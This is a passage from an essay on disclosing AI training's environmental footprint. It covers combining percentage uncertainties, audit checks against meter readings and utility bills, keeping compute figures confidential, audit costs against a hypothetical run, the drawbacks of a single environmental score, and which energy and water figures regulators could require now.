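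When a result comes from multiplying several inputs, *Hugging Carbon* combines their percentage errors like this:

Overall error ≈ √(a² + b² + c²)

If the imaginary run's energy is uncertain by 5%, its PUE by 2% and its electricity water factor by 40%, the overall error is 40.4%. Measuring the energy perfectly would reduce it only to about 40.0%. The formula for combining these errors assumes that they are independent and fairly small, so it does not work when a developer hides its location. The factors for Texas and Washington State give a range of 30 million to 219 million litres for the run's electricity water.

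### Checking the figures

Raza and colleagues accept unaudited reports, arguing that imperfect reporting is better than none. Bistline and colleagues also make outside assurance optional. Both understandably want companies to start reporting. But the 3-watt-hour estimate for a ChatGPT query shows how long a bad number can circulate, and an official reporting form would give such a number more authority.

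The most useful simple check for an auditor is to add up the shares assigned to all the site's users and compare the total with the meter reading. This would have exposed the allocation error in the Lucie study, because the same method could have assigned the entire site's water to other users of the same machines as well.

A second check compares energy with hardware use. The imaginary run used about 21.9 million accelerator-hours and 23 GWh, or 1.05 kilowatt-hours per accelerator-hour, which is between the averages for Jean Zay and the final Olmo 3 runs. A developer that reported half as much energy for the same hardware use would need to explain why. The auditor could also compare the operator's water readings with the utility's bills, which come from a separate company, and recalculate a random sample of jobs from the original logs.

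Fernandez and colleagues suggest adding resource data to the tests that government institutes already run on some models before release. Those institutes could receive the data securely, but they test capabilities, and an environmental auditor would probably be better at checking water meter readings.

### Confidentiality and cost

If the hypothetical run used H100s at 40% of their peak speed, a competitor could work out from the accelerator-hours that the run took roughly 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

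Hiding the energy figure would not help if the form still listed on-site water and WUE, because readers could calculate energy from those two, as Amazon's figures showed. A standard therefore has to specify which figures can be published together. Regulators could receive the full form, and the public a version that gives hardware and energy in broad bands. Water would need the same treatment wherever readers could use it to work out the energy. The site's total water use should still be reported exactly, because it combines many customers' work and is the figure a town needs.

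Bistline and colleagues argue that disclosure may serve providers' own interests. They cite research on open models which found that laboratory benchmarks overstate the energy use of large-scale inference by 4 to 20 times, so a provider that publishes nothing may be blamed for energy it never used. This gives efficient providers a good reason to disclose, but inefficient ones would do better to publish nothing, so a voluntary scheme would tend to collect favorable figures.

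The cost of reporting looks small next to the cost of a large training run. Denain and Wu assume that renting an accelerator costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, which puts the imaginary run at $33 million to $66 million. A $100,000 audit would add at most 0.3%. The same audit would be out of all proportion for a model fine-tuned in one GPU-hour. Raza and colleagues acknowledge the worry that reporting rules favour large companies. A threshold based on the amount of computing used would address most of that worry. In their OLMo study, Morrison and colleagues likewise place the responsibility on those who train the largest models.

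### Whether to publish a single score

A single score would be easy to use in a purchasing decision, but someone would have to decide how much each category of environmental impact counts. Fernandez and colleagues point to ready-made conversion factors, such as the US Environmental Protection Agency's TRACI, that turn an inventory of resources and pollutants into environmental impacts, but those impacts are still in separate categories.

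The choice of weights matters even when only water is counted. Suppose the developer could have trained the imaginary model at a dry-cooled site with a WUE of zero and a PUE of 1.35. Generating the electricity would then have consumed 81 million litres, compared with a total of 75 million for the original site. The original site has the smaller footprint if every litre counts equally, but the dry-cooled site does if a litre of the town's drinking water counts for more than two litres at a power station. Both weightings are defensible, and a score would not show which one its designers had picked.

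Adding metals makes this even harder. Buyers who want a score can calculate one from the separate figures, using weights that suit their own priorities, but nobody can work out the separate figures from a score alone.

### What regulators could require now

*Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* offers a timetable. Cloud companies would report each customer's energy and carbon in 2026–27, first voluntarily and then by law. In 2028–29, standards bodies would agree on a method for measuring AI's water use, and chip makers would publish the carbon, water and material footprint of each chip.

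The timetable is reasonable for chips but too slow for water. Operators already know how much electricity their machines use, and the utility knows how much water it delivers to the site. Developers have job logs and know which model they started from. Regulators could therefore now require companies to report energy, location, dates, accelerator-hours, parent model and on-site water withdrawal, at least for large runs. The same form could include an estimate of the water used to generate the electricity, with its inputs shown. Operators could also start reporting when they buy and retire machines.

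Collecting some of the remaining data would require new meters. Microsoft has no discharge meters at most of its sites, so on-site consumption would often be an estimate at first. Measuring water separately for AI halls would also require some plumbing work.

The remaining data has to come from suppliers. Only chip and memory makers can report how much water is used per working chip, and they would have to collect material data from the companies that make their connectors and power supplies. A regulator could begin with the few accelerator models used for most training, since all developers using the same accelerator could use the same data sheet. Until those sheets exist, developers should enter "data unavailable" on the form or give a clearly marked estimate.
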